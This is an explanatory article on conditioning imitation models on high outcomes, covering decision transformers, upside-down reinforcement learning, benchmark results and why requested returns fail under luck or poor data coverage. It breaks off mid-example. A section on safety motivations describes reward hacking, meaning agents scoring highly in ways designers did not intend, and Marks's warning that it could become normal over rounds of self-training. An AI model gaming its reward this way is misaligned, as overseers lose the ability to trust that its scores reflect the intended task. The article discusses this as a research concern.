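# Conditioning on high outcomes as a route to superhuman AI without reinforcement learning

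## What does it mean to ask an imitator for a high outcome?

Conditioning on high outcomes is a way to get good behaviour from a machine-learning model trained only to imitate. The developer records how well each training example turned out and trains the model to predict what the demonstrator did given that result. When using the model, the developer supplies a high result as though it had already happened, and the model produces the behaviour that went with such results in its training data. Developers have applied the idea to video games, robots and written text. AI safety researchers took it up because it might yield very capable systems without reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced superhuman Go and chess programs.

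### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Imitation and reinforcement learning both produce a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In chess, the situation is the position on the board and the action is a move. An episode is one complete run, such as a whole game. At each step the environment may give a reward, which is a number, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) uses these terms in much the same way and calls the policy that collected the training data the behaviour policy. In practice, the behaviour policy is often a mixture of many people and programs.

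The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a person steers a robot or a simulated character while a computer records each situation and the action the person took. Training then adjusts the policy to give the recorded actions a high probability. This procedure doesn't use reward, so a perfect imitation of a chess player would include blunders at the same rate as the player makes them.

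Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy on rewards. The policy acts, the environment gives it a score, and training makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely. Jaeger and Geiger point out that because the learner collects its own data, it can find solutions that no fixed set of human examples contains.

Plain imitation should therefore stay close to its demonstrators' performance, and *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple kind of task. If a model copies a group of experts exactly, and each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer, the model answers each question as if it had picked an expert at random, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest. If three people get 40%, 60% and 80% of a set of questions right, their perfect imitator gets 60% on average.

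Real imitators also make mistakes, which can compound over a long task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps an object slightly out of line. The demonstrators grasped it properly, so the robot is now in a situation they never saw, and it has no example of how to recover.

The best-known direct comparison of reinforcement learning with imitation comes from Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained one network by reinforcement learning, on games it played against itself, and a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. The imitator started out stronger, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training, even though the imitator remained better at predicting human moves.

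### Recording the result

Behavioural cloning ignores how each episode ended, even though the developer often has that information. Return-conditioned imitation still trains the model to predict the demonstrator's action, but also gives it the return as an input, so it can learn that weak and strong games contain different moves. In long tasks, this input is usually the return-to-go, the total reward from the current step to the end of the episode.

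*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) illustrates the method with Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. A model trained on human games plays like a typical human when it is given no score. If it is given a high score as input, it should play like a human who is on the way to that score. Decision transformers work on this principle, treating a game as a sequence to continue, as a language model continues a sentence.

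When the outcome is only success or failure, an even simpler method is to discard the failed episodes and imitate the rest. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls the general principle success conditioning and defines it as acting as the behaviour policy would have acted, given that it went on to succeed. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, filtering out the failures gives the same policy as training on every episode, labelled with its outcome, and then conditioning on the success label.

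### What the request does to the probabilities

Russo derives the effect of the request from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here π₀(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is its chance of eventually succeeding if it takes that action, and V(s) is its average chance of succeeding from that situation. π₊(a | s) is the probability of the action after conditioning on success. Conditioning scales each action's probability in proportion to its chance of success, so an action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as probable.

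Suppose demonstrators choose between two actions, A and B. They choose A 90% of the time, and it succeeds in 20% of cases. They choose B 10% of the time, and it succeeds in 60% of cases. In a hundred episodes, A succeeds in 18 of its 90 and B succeeds in 6 of its 10, for a total of 24 successes.

If we keep only the successes, B accounts for 6 of the 24, so a model conditioned on success chooses B 25% of the time and A the other 75%. Its success rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60%, or 30%, up from 24%, and nobody had to tell the model that B was better. But always choosing B would succeed 60% of the time.

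The shortfall comes from conditioning on success, not from poor training, since the calculation assumes a perfect model. The conditioned model reproduces what the demonstrators did when they succeeded, which was mostly A because they nearly always chose A. A reinforcement learner instead compares the two actions' success rates and settles on the action with the higher rate. Having the conditioned model always take its most probable action makes matters worse here, because that action is still A and the success rate drops to 20%, below that of the original data.

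Repeating the procedure does close the gap. If the developer lets the conditioned policy act, records the new results and conditions on success again, the odds of B against A triple with every round, because B succeeds three times as often as A. The probability of B rises from 10% to 25%, then 50%, 75% and 90%. After the fourth round, the policy succeeds 56% of the time. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that for a broad class of problems this process approaches the best policy that can be built from actions the original policy sometimes took. It is limited to those actions because the formula multiplies existing probabilities, and an action that starts at zero stays at zero. If the demonstrators never tried some action C that always works, exact conditioning will never find it.

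Two complications arise outside the toy case. The first is that in tasks with many steps, Q(s, a) measures how often the *behaviour policy* succeeds after the action. Suppose a chess sacrifice wins by force if the player follows it up correctly, but the amateurs in the data usually don't. The sacrifice will have a poor success rate in their games, so a model conditioned on winning will play it less often than they did.

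Most tasks have graded scores, which helps the method because a developer can ask for a more demanding outcome than "success". If A never earns more than 50 points and B sometimes earns 60, a request for 60 points selects B every time. How high a score a developer can usefully request depends on whether the high scores in the data came from good choices or good luck.

### The same request in words

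A language model is also a policy. In Russo's account, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the behaviour policy is how the model ordinarily continues text, in imitation of its training data. If a user starts the text with "by a leading expert", the formula applies with "an expert wrote this" replacing "this succeeded".

Suppose experts wrote one in fifty of the texts that begin a certain way, but one in five of those that go on to use a particular technical term. Knowing that the author is an expert then makes the term ten times as probable, raising it from 1% to 10%, for example. The same reweighting happens at each following word. Marks similarly describes a prompt as selecting the part of the training distribution from which the model samples.

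The two kinds of request differ in where the label comes from. A game program computes the score, and the number means the same thing in every episode. People write "by a leading expert" on textbooks and also on advertisements for diet pills, and the model has learned which text tends to follow the phrase. The calculation above holds to the extent that text with that label was actually written by experts.

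### Better than what?

The claim that a conditioned model "outperforms its data" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The lowest standard is to do better than the typical training example. The increase from 24% to 30% meets this standard, and conditioning on a high outcome meets it by construction when some actions work better than others.

The next possible meaning is an outcome better than every example in the training data. If the recorded games of Breakout end with scores between 10 and 300, a model that scores 300 on request has only matched the best of them, and it must score more to exceed them. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different standard, which they call transcendence. It requires the model's average score to exceed that of the best individual expert. If that expert averages 100 points but once scored 300, a model that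 averages 150 meets the standard even if it never scores more than 300.

Imitators can meet Zhang and colleagues' standard without any request for a high outcome. The team trained chess models on games by online players rated below a fixed limit. Models limited to players rated under 1000 and under 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at low temperature, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable move almost every time instead of drawing moves in proportion to their probability. Weak players blunder in different ways, so picking the most common move works like a majority vote that cancels out many of the blunders. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain, which the team attributed to less varied data. These results don't contradict the proof about averages, which covers only models that draw their answers in proportion to their probability.

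In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with facts about fictional people and places. They trained a small language model on the writings of 100 simulated experts. Each expert was right about only a fifth of the facts and wrong at random about the rest, but the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In other cases, a model can draw on whichever expert knows the subject, or combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could answer alone.

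The highest bar is superhuman performance, which means doing better than any human. A chess rating of 1500 is far below that, though it is higher than the rating of every player in the training set. Conversely, a model that imitated the games of a superhuman Go program could be stronger than any person but still weaker than the program.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are by definition missing from the human record. In their example, an agent trained on the experts of 300 years ago might reason about a physical problem in Newton's terms. Prompting it for the very best physicist in that data would presumably produce Newtonian physics, not quantum mechanics. The argument is stronger against plain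 copying than against a model that combines what many people knew separately, since some discoveries are combinations of this kind.

### Why safety researchers took an interest

A reinforcement learner learns to do whatever earns reward, including reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. An imitator instead learns to do what its demonstrators did. If people never cheated in the recorded games, the model should assign cheating a low probability even where it would raise the score. Many safety researchers would therefore prefer to build systems by imitation, provided that those systems were capable enough.

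The proviso concerns the alignment tax, which is the performance lost or extra expense incurred by using a safer method. Developers under competitive pressure are unlikely to accept a large one. If conditioning on high outcomes had matched reinforcement learning, the tax would have been close to zero, and developers would have had a less goal-directed way to build strong systems. In the example with two actions, the tax is large because a single request yields 30%, while reinforcement learning would reach 60%.

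Marks's post attributes several safety advantages to conditioned imitators. Marks expected them to perform at the upper end of human ability, but did not expect them to do much better than that or to explore novel strategies, because their behaviour rests on copying people. Marks concluded that they "seem to carry a large alignment tax". To remedy this, Marks proposed letting the model act, adding its attempts to the training data, and continuing to request high results, much like the repeated rounds that raised B from 10% to 90%. But each round also shifts what the model imitates slightly from people towards itself, and Marks warned that reward hacking might come to look normal after enough rounds.

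## How do upside-down reinforcement learning and decision transformers work?

Marks's 2022 proposal to retrain a conditioned model on its own attempts resembles an earlier algorithm, upside-down reinforcement learning. Schmidhuber (2019) introduced the idea in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) implemented it in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Many reinforcement learning methods train a model to predict how much reward an action will bring. The upside-down method instead gives the model the desired reward as an input. The decision transformer, introduced in 2021, does the same with a fixed collection of recorded episodes.

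### Learning to follow commands

In upside-down reinforcement learning, the model receives the current situation and a command, such as "Get 200 points in the next 300 steps." The command specifies a desired return and a desired horizon, which is the number of steps allowed for collecting that return.

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with a simple environment. From the starting situation, action 1 earns 2 points and leads to a second situation, where the only move loses 1 point and ends the episode. Action 2 earns 1 point and ends the episode immediately. An agent commanded to get 2 points in one step should take action 1, and an agent commanded to get 1 point in one step should take action 2. If the command is to get 1 point in two steps, the agent should take action 1, because 2 − 1 = 1.

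In an environment this small, the program can estimate the probability of each action by counting. It looks up every recorded stretch of play that began in the current situation, lasted the commanded number of steps and earned the commanded return. If 40 stretches match and 30 of them began with action 1, then action 1 gets a probability of 75%. In realistic tasks, most commands match no recorded stretch, so Srivastava and colleagues train a neural network to estimate these probabilities by generalising from similar cases.

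The agent needs no demonstrations, because it generates its own data:

1. The agent plays some episodes at random, and the program stores them.
2. The program labels the stored episodes in hindsight. For each step, it works out how much reward the agent went on to collect and how many steps that took, and treats this result as the command. An agent that aimed for 200 points and got 40 has produced a correct example of how to get 40.
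3. Supervised training adjusts the network to give the recorded action a high probability, given the situation and the hindsight command.
4. The program chooses a more ambitious command. It takes the best stored episodes, sets the horizon to their average length, and picks a desired return between their average return and one standard deviation above it. If the best episodes average 100 points with a standard deviation of 15, the new command asks for something between 100 and 115.
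5. The agent plays new episodes under these commands. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the desired return and takes one step off the horizon. It stores the new episodes and goes back to step 2.

The agent samples its actions from the network's probabilities, so some new episodes score higher than the old ones, and these raise the next command. The program also keeps only a fixed number of the best episodes. Scores therefore improve both because the agent is given commands for higher scores and because weak episodes are removed. Removing weak episodes would raise scores even if the commands had no effect on the network's output.

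Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the network used its commands by giving a trained agent a range of them in a game about landing a spacecraft. The returns it obtained had a correlation of about 0.98 with the returns requested. Some other agents failed to produce very low returns on request, probably because the program had already discarded their early, bad episodes.

When the team added the command to the network's inputs, results varied widely between runs. Early in training, when all the episodes are similar, a network can predict actions fairly well without using the command, and it may never learn to use it. The team fixed this by having the command multiply the network's internal signals, which makes the command hard to ignore.

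Schmidhuber's original proposal took a training example from every stretch of play between two moments in an episode, labeled with that stretch's own return and length. A single run of 1,000 steps therefore yields about half a million examples. Srivastava and colleagues used only the stretches that ran to the end of an episode, since they cared about total scores.

### How well it did

Srivastava and colleagues compared their agent with established reinforcement learning algorithms on four simulated tasks, with 20 training runs for each method. They described the tasks as solved problems that were useful for comparing methods fairly, not for setting records.

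In the spacecraft game, LunarLander, every method scored above the 200 points that count as solving it. The upside-down agent did about as well as DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the value of each action, and worse than A2C, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. It comfortably beat both in TakeCover, where the player dodges fireballs and the agent receives only screen images. At making a three-link robot swim, it beat the standard algorithms TRPO and PPO and matched DDPG, another standard algorithm. But it was much slower on the last task, balancing a double pendulum on a moving cart. The other algorithms typically solved that task within a million steps, while several upside-down runs had not solved it after five million.

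The team then withheld all reward until the last step of each episode. The standard algorithms became unstable, slowed down badly or failed. In LunarLander, only A2C still reached a good score, and only under a few of the settings tried. The upside-down agent kept most of its performance, and on the pendulum it improved. This difference arises because value-based algorithms usually pass estimates back one step at a time, so information about a final reward needs many updates to reach the first actions. Hindsight labelling avoids this delay by attaching the final result directly to every action.

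### A parallel method

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) independently arrived at almost the same loop in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They tried two kinds of label, the return and the advantage. The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the average result from the same situation. If a player usually scores another 50 points from some position but scores 58 after a particular move, that move has an advantage of 8.

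The advantage version did substantially better on every task. It averaged 238 in LunarLander, compared with about 150 in the first report on upside-down reinforcement learning, and it beat TRPO and did at least as well as PPO. Kumar and colleagues still acknowledged a significant gap between it and the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

When trained on a fixed dataset from a mediocre agent, with no chance to collect more, the version conditioned on returns did about as well as plain behavioural cloning. Only the version conditioned on advantages clearly did better than the behaviour in the data. But to calculate an advantage, the program must first learn to predict the average result from each situation, the kind of reward prediction that the upside-down approach was meant to avoid.

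### The decision transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) focuses mainly on learning from a fixed dataset of recorded episodes, without collecting new ones. This is called offline reinforcement learning, and it suits fields such as medicine or robotics, where trial and error can be dangerous or expensive. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

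The program first turns each episode into a sequence. Every time step contributes three tokens: the return-to-go, the situation and the action.

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, R̂₃, s₃, a₃, …

Here R̂ₜ is the return-to-go at step t. The transformer reads the most recent K steps, usually 20 for simulated robots and 30 for Atari games, and predicts each action from the tokens before it. A mask hides the later tokens.

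For games with a fixed set of buttons, training minimises

L = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | R̂ₜ₋ₖ₊₁, sₜ₋ₖ₊₁, aₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, R̂ₜ, sₜ)

where k is the number of steps the model reads. This is the usual loss for behavioural cloning, with the returns-to-go among the inputs. For robots, whose actions are continuous motor forces, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded forces. Neither version contains a term that favours high returns. A bad episode with an honest label counts for as much as a good one.

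Suppose the data from a three-step game contain two episodes with the same opening situation. In the first, the player goes left and earns 3, 1 and 0 points, so the steps are labeled with returns-to-go of 4, 1 and 0. In the second, the player goes right and earns 2, 0 and 6 points, so the labels are 8, 6 and 6. Going left earns more on the first step, but the model learns to associate "left" with a label of 4 and "right" with a label of 8.

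To use the trained model, the developer sets a target of 8 points. The model receives the number 8 and the opening situation, and chooses "right". This earns 2 points, which the program subtracts from the target, leaving 6. The model then receives the history (8, the opening situation, "right", 6 and the new situation) and takes the second action from the good episode. That earns nothing, so the target stays at 6. The third action earns 6 points and the target reaches 0.

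If the last action had earned only 1 point, the episode would have ended 5 points short of the target. The model doesn't plan ahead or check whether the target is reachable.

### The scores of 2021

For Atari, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 steps per game, which was 1% of the experience a DQN agent had gathered while learning that game. They mainly compared their results with those of Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), then the leading offline method. CQL learns to predict the return of each action and lowers its predictions for actions that are rare in the data, because those predictions are unreliable. In the table below, random play scores 0 and a professional human player scores 100.

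| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Cloning all episodes | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The decision transformer had the highest score at Breakout, although the standard deviation across three training runs was 97.5. It scored far below the best method at Qbert, and no method scored well at Seaquest. The decision transformer's Breakout score is well above the human score, but it was imitating a program rather than a person, so this is no evidence that imitating people leads to superhuman play.

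The second test used simulated robots from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets. Three robots (a running "cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker) each came with three datasets. "Medium" data came from a partly trained agent, "medium-replay" data from everything such an agent experienced while training to that level, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of partly and fully trained agents. Scores were scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert program. Over the nine datasets, the decision transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9 and plain cloning 46.4. With a fourth robot, Reacher, included, the averages were 69.2, 54.2 and 47.7. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the decision transformer's 74.7 with CQL's 54.2, which overstates the lead because only the CQL figure includes Reacher.

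Chen and colleagues also repeated the experiment of withholding reward until the end. On the hopper's medium-expert data, CQL's score dropped from 111.0 to 9.0, while the decision transformer's barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3.

The third test, Key-to-Door, tested memory of an early action. The agent must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room and reach a door in the third, and it gets a reward only if it arrives with the key. The training data were random walks, few of which succeeded. After training on 1,000 walks, the decision transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 13.1% for CQL and 1.4% for plain cloning. With 10,000 walks it reached 94.6%, while the other two hardly improved.

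### Cloning only the best episodes

These results seem to favour the transformer, but Chen and colleagues also tested a much cruder method. They sorted the episodes by return, kept the best 10%, 25% or 40%, and trained an ordinary imitator on those.

On eight of the robot datasets, cloning the best 10% of episodes averaged 56.7, slightly more than the decision transformer's 56.1, while cloning all of them averaged 39.5. The fraction mattered most where the data were most mixed. On the hopper's medium-replay data, cloning the best 10% scored 70.6, the best 25% scored 58.6, the best 40% scored 31.0 and the full dataset scored 27.6. In Key-to-Door, cloning only the successful walks gave success rates of 69.9% and 95.1%, practically the same as the transformer's.

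So on these tasks, nearly all of the gain over plain cloning came from knowing which episodes had gone well. It made little difference whether the developer used that knowledge to discard episodes or to label them, which is consistent with Russo's result for a model that fits unlimited data perfectly.

The two methods performed differently on Atari, where data were limited. The best 10% of 500,000 steps is only 50,000, and a network that must learn to interpret screen images from so few examples plays very badly. In Pong, the network trained on the best 10% scored 2.5, while one that cloned everything scored 85.2. Labelling had an advantage here because the decision transformer can learn how the ball moves from a weak episode without adopting the weak play, which the label distinguishes from strong play.

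Four years later, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) revisited this comparison in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They used the nine robot datasets with all reward moved to the last step, a setting where earlier work had found the decision transformer strong. A small ordinary network trained to imitate the best 10% of episodes averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the decision transformer. The simpler method scored higher on seven of the nine datasets, with about half as many parameters and a third of the training time.

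The gap is small compared with the variation between runs (about 6 points for both methods), so the result is better read as a tie. A tie is enough to support Omori and colleagues' argument that when the final reward only marks an episode as good or bad, a return-to-go label adds no information beyond what filtering provides. They also trained a transformer on only the best 10% of episodes, and it did slightly worse than the one trained on all episodes (72.9 against 75.4). This hints that the decision transformer does learn something from weaker episodes, even with robot data.

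### What the transformer contributes

Cloning the best episodes removes the label, but *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) kept it and replaced the transformer with a network that had two hidden layers and no memory. RvS is short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". The network predicted the action from the current situation and the average reward per step that it should collect from then on.

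They also found that the earlier comparison used published CQL scores from a version of the robot datasets with known faults, so they reran CQL on the corrected version. The averages below are for the same nine datasets that Chen and colleagues used.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning all episodes | 51.9 |
| Two-layer network given the desired reward | 71.7 |
| Cloning the best 10% | 74.0 |
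| Decision transformer | 74.7 |
| CQL, run again on corrected data | 80.6 |

The decision transformer, which had led CQL by almost 11 points, now trailed it by 6. The two-layer network scored within 3 points of the transformer and achieved almost nine-tenths of the transformer's gain over plain cloning. At least for these robots, the transformer's size and access to past steps added very little.

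The small network did need careful tuning. The best sizes were larger than reinforcement learning usually requires. Emmons and colleagues suggest this is because a conditioned network has to represent the poor policies in the data as well as the good ones, so that it can tell them apart.

Architecture sometimes matters. When Chen and colleagues restricted their Atari model to the current step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. They suggested that recent history helps the model identify which of the many policies in the data to continue. Emmons and colleagues did not test on screen images. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that, on the D4RL robot tasks, its model substantially outperforms the original decision transformer and requires less computation to run. The model doesn't receive the full sequence of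 past returns-to-go, which the paper describes as redundant.

The choice of label had a larger effect than the choice of network. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk to a particular place in a maze. Emmons and colleagues' network averaged 25.6 over six such tasks when they gave it a desired reward, and 53.5 when they gave it the goal's location. The decision transformer averaged 19.8. In a set of kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave and then flipping a switch, their network scored 1.0 with a desired reward and 54.0 with a description of the finished kitchen. Plain cloning, which uses no label, scored 51.5 there. But the location and the kitchen description specify what earns the reward, and a developer often doesn't have that information in a usable form.

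The desired return was also hard to use as a control. Emmons and colleagues trained their network on the walker's medium-expert data, which come from one mediocre and one expert program. When they requested a score of 100, the network got about 70. When they requested 110, it got about 105. It didn't produce scores in between because it could imitate either program but had no examples of intermediate skill. Nobody could have guessed from the data alone that 110 was the right target. The team found good targets by testing them in the simulator, as Chen and colleagues had done.

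### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

These scores are now out of date. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent ranking across five families of D4RL tasks, and the next table averages its scores for each family. IQL, or implicit Q-learning, is a reinforcement learning method that learns the value of actions without evaluating any that are missing from the data. The last two columns show the Value-Guided Decision Transformer of 2025 and Gautam and colleagues' own method. Both are decision transformers with an added critic, a separate network trained to predict how much reward an action will bring.

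| Tasks | Plain cloning | Decision transformer | CQL | IQL | Value-guided (2025) | Trust-guided (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots | 53 | 76 | 77 | 77 | 84 | 86 |
| Robot hand | 17 | 32 | 16 | 20 | 58 | 59 |
| Kitchen | 49 | 54 | 47 | 54 | 71 | 73 |
| Ball in a maze | 62 | 20 | 64 | 39 | 74 | 79 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 33 | 44 | 71 | 74 | 77 | 85 |

The original decision transformer performs about as well as CQL and IQL on the running robots, better than both on the robot hand, and far worse on the mazes. With the ball, it does much worse than plain cloning. Mazes are hard for it because few or no recorded routes lead all the way from the start to the goal. To succeed, an agent has to join the first half of one route to the second half of another, which researchers call stitching. A label that describes a whole episode helps little with this, and the textbook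 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the central limitation of the approach.

Gautam and colleagues point out that the decision transformer learns from histories in the data but, in use, reads a history it has produced itself, which over a long episode becomes unlike any in training. Their method has the model predict the next situation as well as the next action. If those predictions have recently been poor for a given length of history, the method excludes that length. A critic then chooses among the actions proposed from the remaining lengths. When the team added components one at a time on a medium-sized ball maze, the critic improved the score most.

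Rankings like this one deserve some caution because Gautam and colleagues took most of the rival scores from the papers that introduced each method. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scores are often not comparable, because many researchers tune an offline method by repeatedly running it in the environment it is not supposed to touch during training. The amount of tuning varies and is rarely reported. A method whose target return needs tuning benefits from this practice and would score lower where trial runs are expensive. Jackson and colleagues add that most published methods were tested only on the running robots and the robot hand, and that no method is strong on every dataset.

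The benchmarks are also forgiving because, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) points out, the robot tasks are deterministic and the Atari games nearly so. A high return in the data therefore almost always reflects good play rather than luck.

For robots that receive their own positions and speeds as input, Omori and colleagues conclude that the decision transformer is rarely the best choice. Filtered cloning works as well and takes less compute when reward comes only at the end, and they read earlier studies as showing that conventional methods are generally better when reward comes throughout. The variants at the top of the 2026 table still condition on a return, but they also use a critic to predict rewards, which the upside-down method was designed to avoid.

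## Why can asking for a high return produce a poor policy?

The robot and Atari benchmarks involve almost no luck. In tasks where luck matters more, asking for a high return can make a model perform worse than the demonstrators it imitates. Even in tasks that involve no luck, the method can fail if no episode in the data earned the requested return.

### Luck that looks like skill

Suppose demonstrators choose a safe action and a gamble equally often. The safe action always gives a return of 1. The gamble gives a return of 10 with a probability of 1% and a return of 0 otherwise. In 10,000 episodes, the safe action produces 5,000 returns of 1, while the gamble produces about 50 returns of 10 and 4,950 returns of 0.

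If a developer asks for a return of 10, a perfectly trained model gambles every time, because every episode that returned 10 began with the gamble. It earns 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 on average. Always choosing the safe action would earn 1, and even the demonstrators averaged 0.55. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses the same example with payoffs ten times as large.

More data would not help, since the model has correctly learned what preceded a return of 10. Asking for 10 doubles the chance of getting it, from 0.5% to 1%. But the request favors actions that make that particular return more likely, while the developer wanted a high average return.

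Asking for a return of 1 would solve this problem if the developer knew that 1 was the right number, but it fails in a similar game from *You Can't Count on Luck*. The game has three actions, and the data come from a player who chooses among them at random. The first action always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall, and the third is also a losing gamble. Of the episodes that returned exactly 1, two-thirds used the first action and one-third used the second. A model asked for 1 chooses actions in those proportions, so it averages 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3, or about −0.17.

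A decision transformer trained on this game averaged at most −0.02, whatever return the researchers requested. CQL, which estimates the average result of each action, earned the full 1. The researchers also tested both methods on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. The decision transformer won about 57% of its games and CQL about 70%. Increasing the decision transformer's training data from 5% of the dataset to all five million steps made no difference.

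### Optimism on the road

In driving, luck often depends on what other drivers do. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang et al., 2022) simulates a car following another along a straight road. Half the time, the car in front brakes hard at the last moment. Otherwise it speeds up and drives away. The following car cannot predict which will happen. It earns reward for distance covered and loses 100 points if it crashes. The training data came from controllers that ranged from cautious to reckless.

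| Policy | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision transformer, asked for the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision transformer, asked for the best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision transformer, with a hand-tuned request | 73.4 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

When asked for the highest return, the decision transformer crashed every time the car in front braked. The highest returns in the data came from aggressive driving behind a car that happened to speed up. Asking for a lower return prevented the crashes but made the car too cautious when the road was clear. Villaflor and colleagues found a target return that worked fairly well, but they called it arbitrary and expected such a target to be very hard to find in more complex traffic.

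Results from CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, are mixed. In dense town traffic, the decision transformer completed 92% of routes when asked for the maximum return, compared with 95% for plain cloning, a gap well within the variation between runs. On a harder set of city and motorway routes, the decision transformer scored 63 with the same kind of request and plain cloning scored 52, again with wide variation. So asking for a high return can still work better than plain cloning when the demonstrators' driving varies in quality.

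### The conditions for success

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out conditions under which the method is guaranteed to do well. They assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, and they require three things:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earned exactly the requested return.
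- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each situation has a usual result, and the chance of any other result is at most ε.
- **A consistent target.** The requested return falls by the amount of each reward received, as it does in the decision transformer.

If an episode lasts H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, then

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The possible shortfall therefore grows with the amount of luck, the rarity of the requested return and the square of the episode's length. Luck and rarity multiply each other because, when very few episodes earned the requested return, most of those episodes can be flukes.

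In a deterministic task, ε is 0 and the model achieves exactly the return the developer requests. If that is the best achievable return, the policy is optimal. But a small ε guarantees little when α is also small. In the opening example, the gamble gives its usual result 99% of the time, so ε is 0.01. Only 0.5% of episodes earned the top return, so α is 0.005. With returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound on the shortfall is 0.01 × (200 + 2) × 1², or 2.02. The shortfall cannot exceed 1 anyway, so this bound guarantees nothing.

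Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a further example in which no request works well. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad action succeeds 10% of the time, but demonstrators choose the bad action in 90% of episodes. In 100 episodes, each action produces 9 successes. A model asked for success therefore chooses between them evenly and succeeds half the time, although always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time. Asking for failure, the only other return in the data, gives a worse result.

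### When nobody earned enough

The coverage condition can be hard to meet even in a task without luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one in which the first action leads to one of two branches. In the good branch, each right action earns 1 point, but demonstrators choose the right action only 10% of the time. In the poor branch, each right action earns half a point, and demonstrators choose it 50% of the time. A wrong action in either branch ends the scoring.

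A demonstrator has about a 1% chance of earning 2 points in the good branch, which takes two right actions, and about a 6% chance in the poor branch, which takes four. A request for 2 points therefore favours the poor branch, as does a request for any other whole number of points that the poor branch can readily yield. Only a request above the poor branch's limit favours the good branch. In a 20-step episode that limit is 10 points, and a developer would need roughly ten billion episodes to see one that exceeds it.

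The team found a similar effect in a simulation of a point moving across a plane. The point earned reward inside a goal area and lost reward in a ring around it. The data came from random walks, which spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so few or none had a positive total. The return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive total. They did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, though not as well as IQL, a value-based method.

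Scarce data can also favour return conditioning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the decision transformer outperformed the value-based methods when trained on just 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand handling a pen. The demonstrations were good, and there were too few to estimate the value of every action reliably. The value-based methods recovered when trained on 5,000 expert demonstrations.

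### Stitching

A task requires stitching when the data contain every move of a good solution but no single episode contains them all. The maze below has the same structure as another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the prize.

| Recorded walk | Return |
|---|---|
| Start → junction → dead end | 0 |
| Start → pond | 0 |
| Side door → junction → prize | 1 |

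Half of the walks from the start take the first route and half take the second. Anyone can see from this table how to get from the start to the prize.

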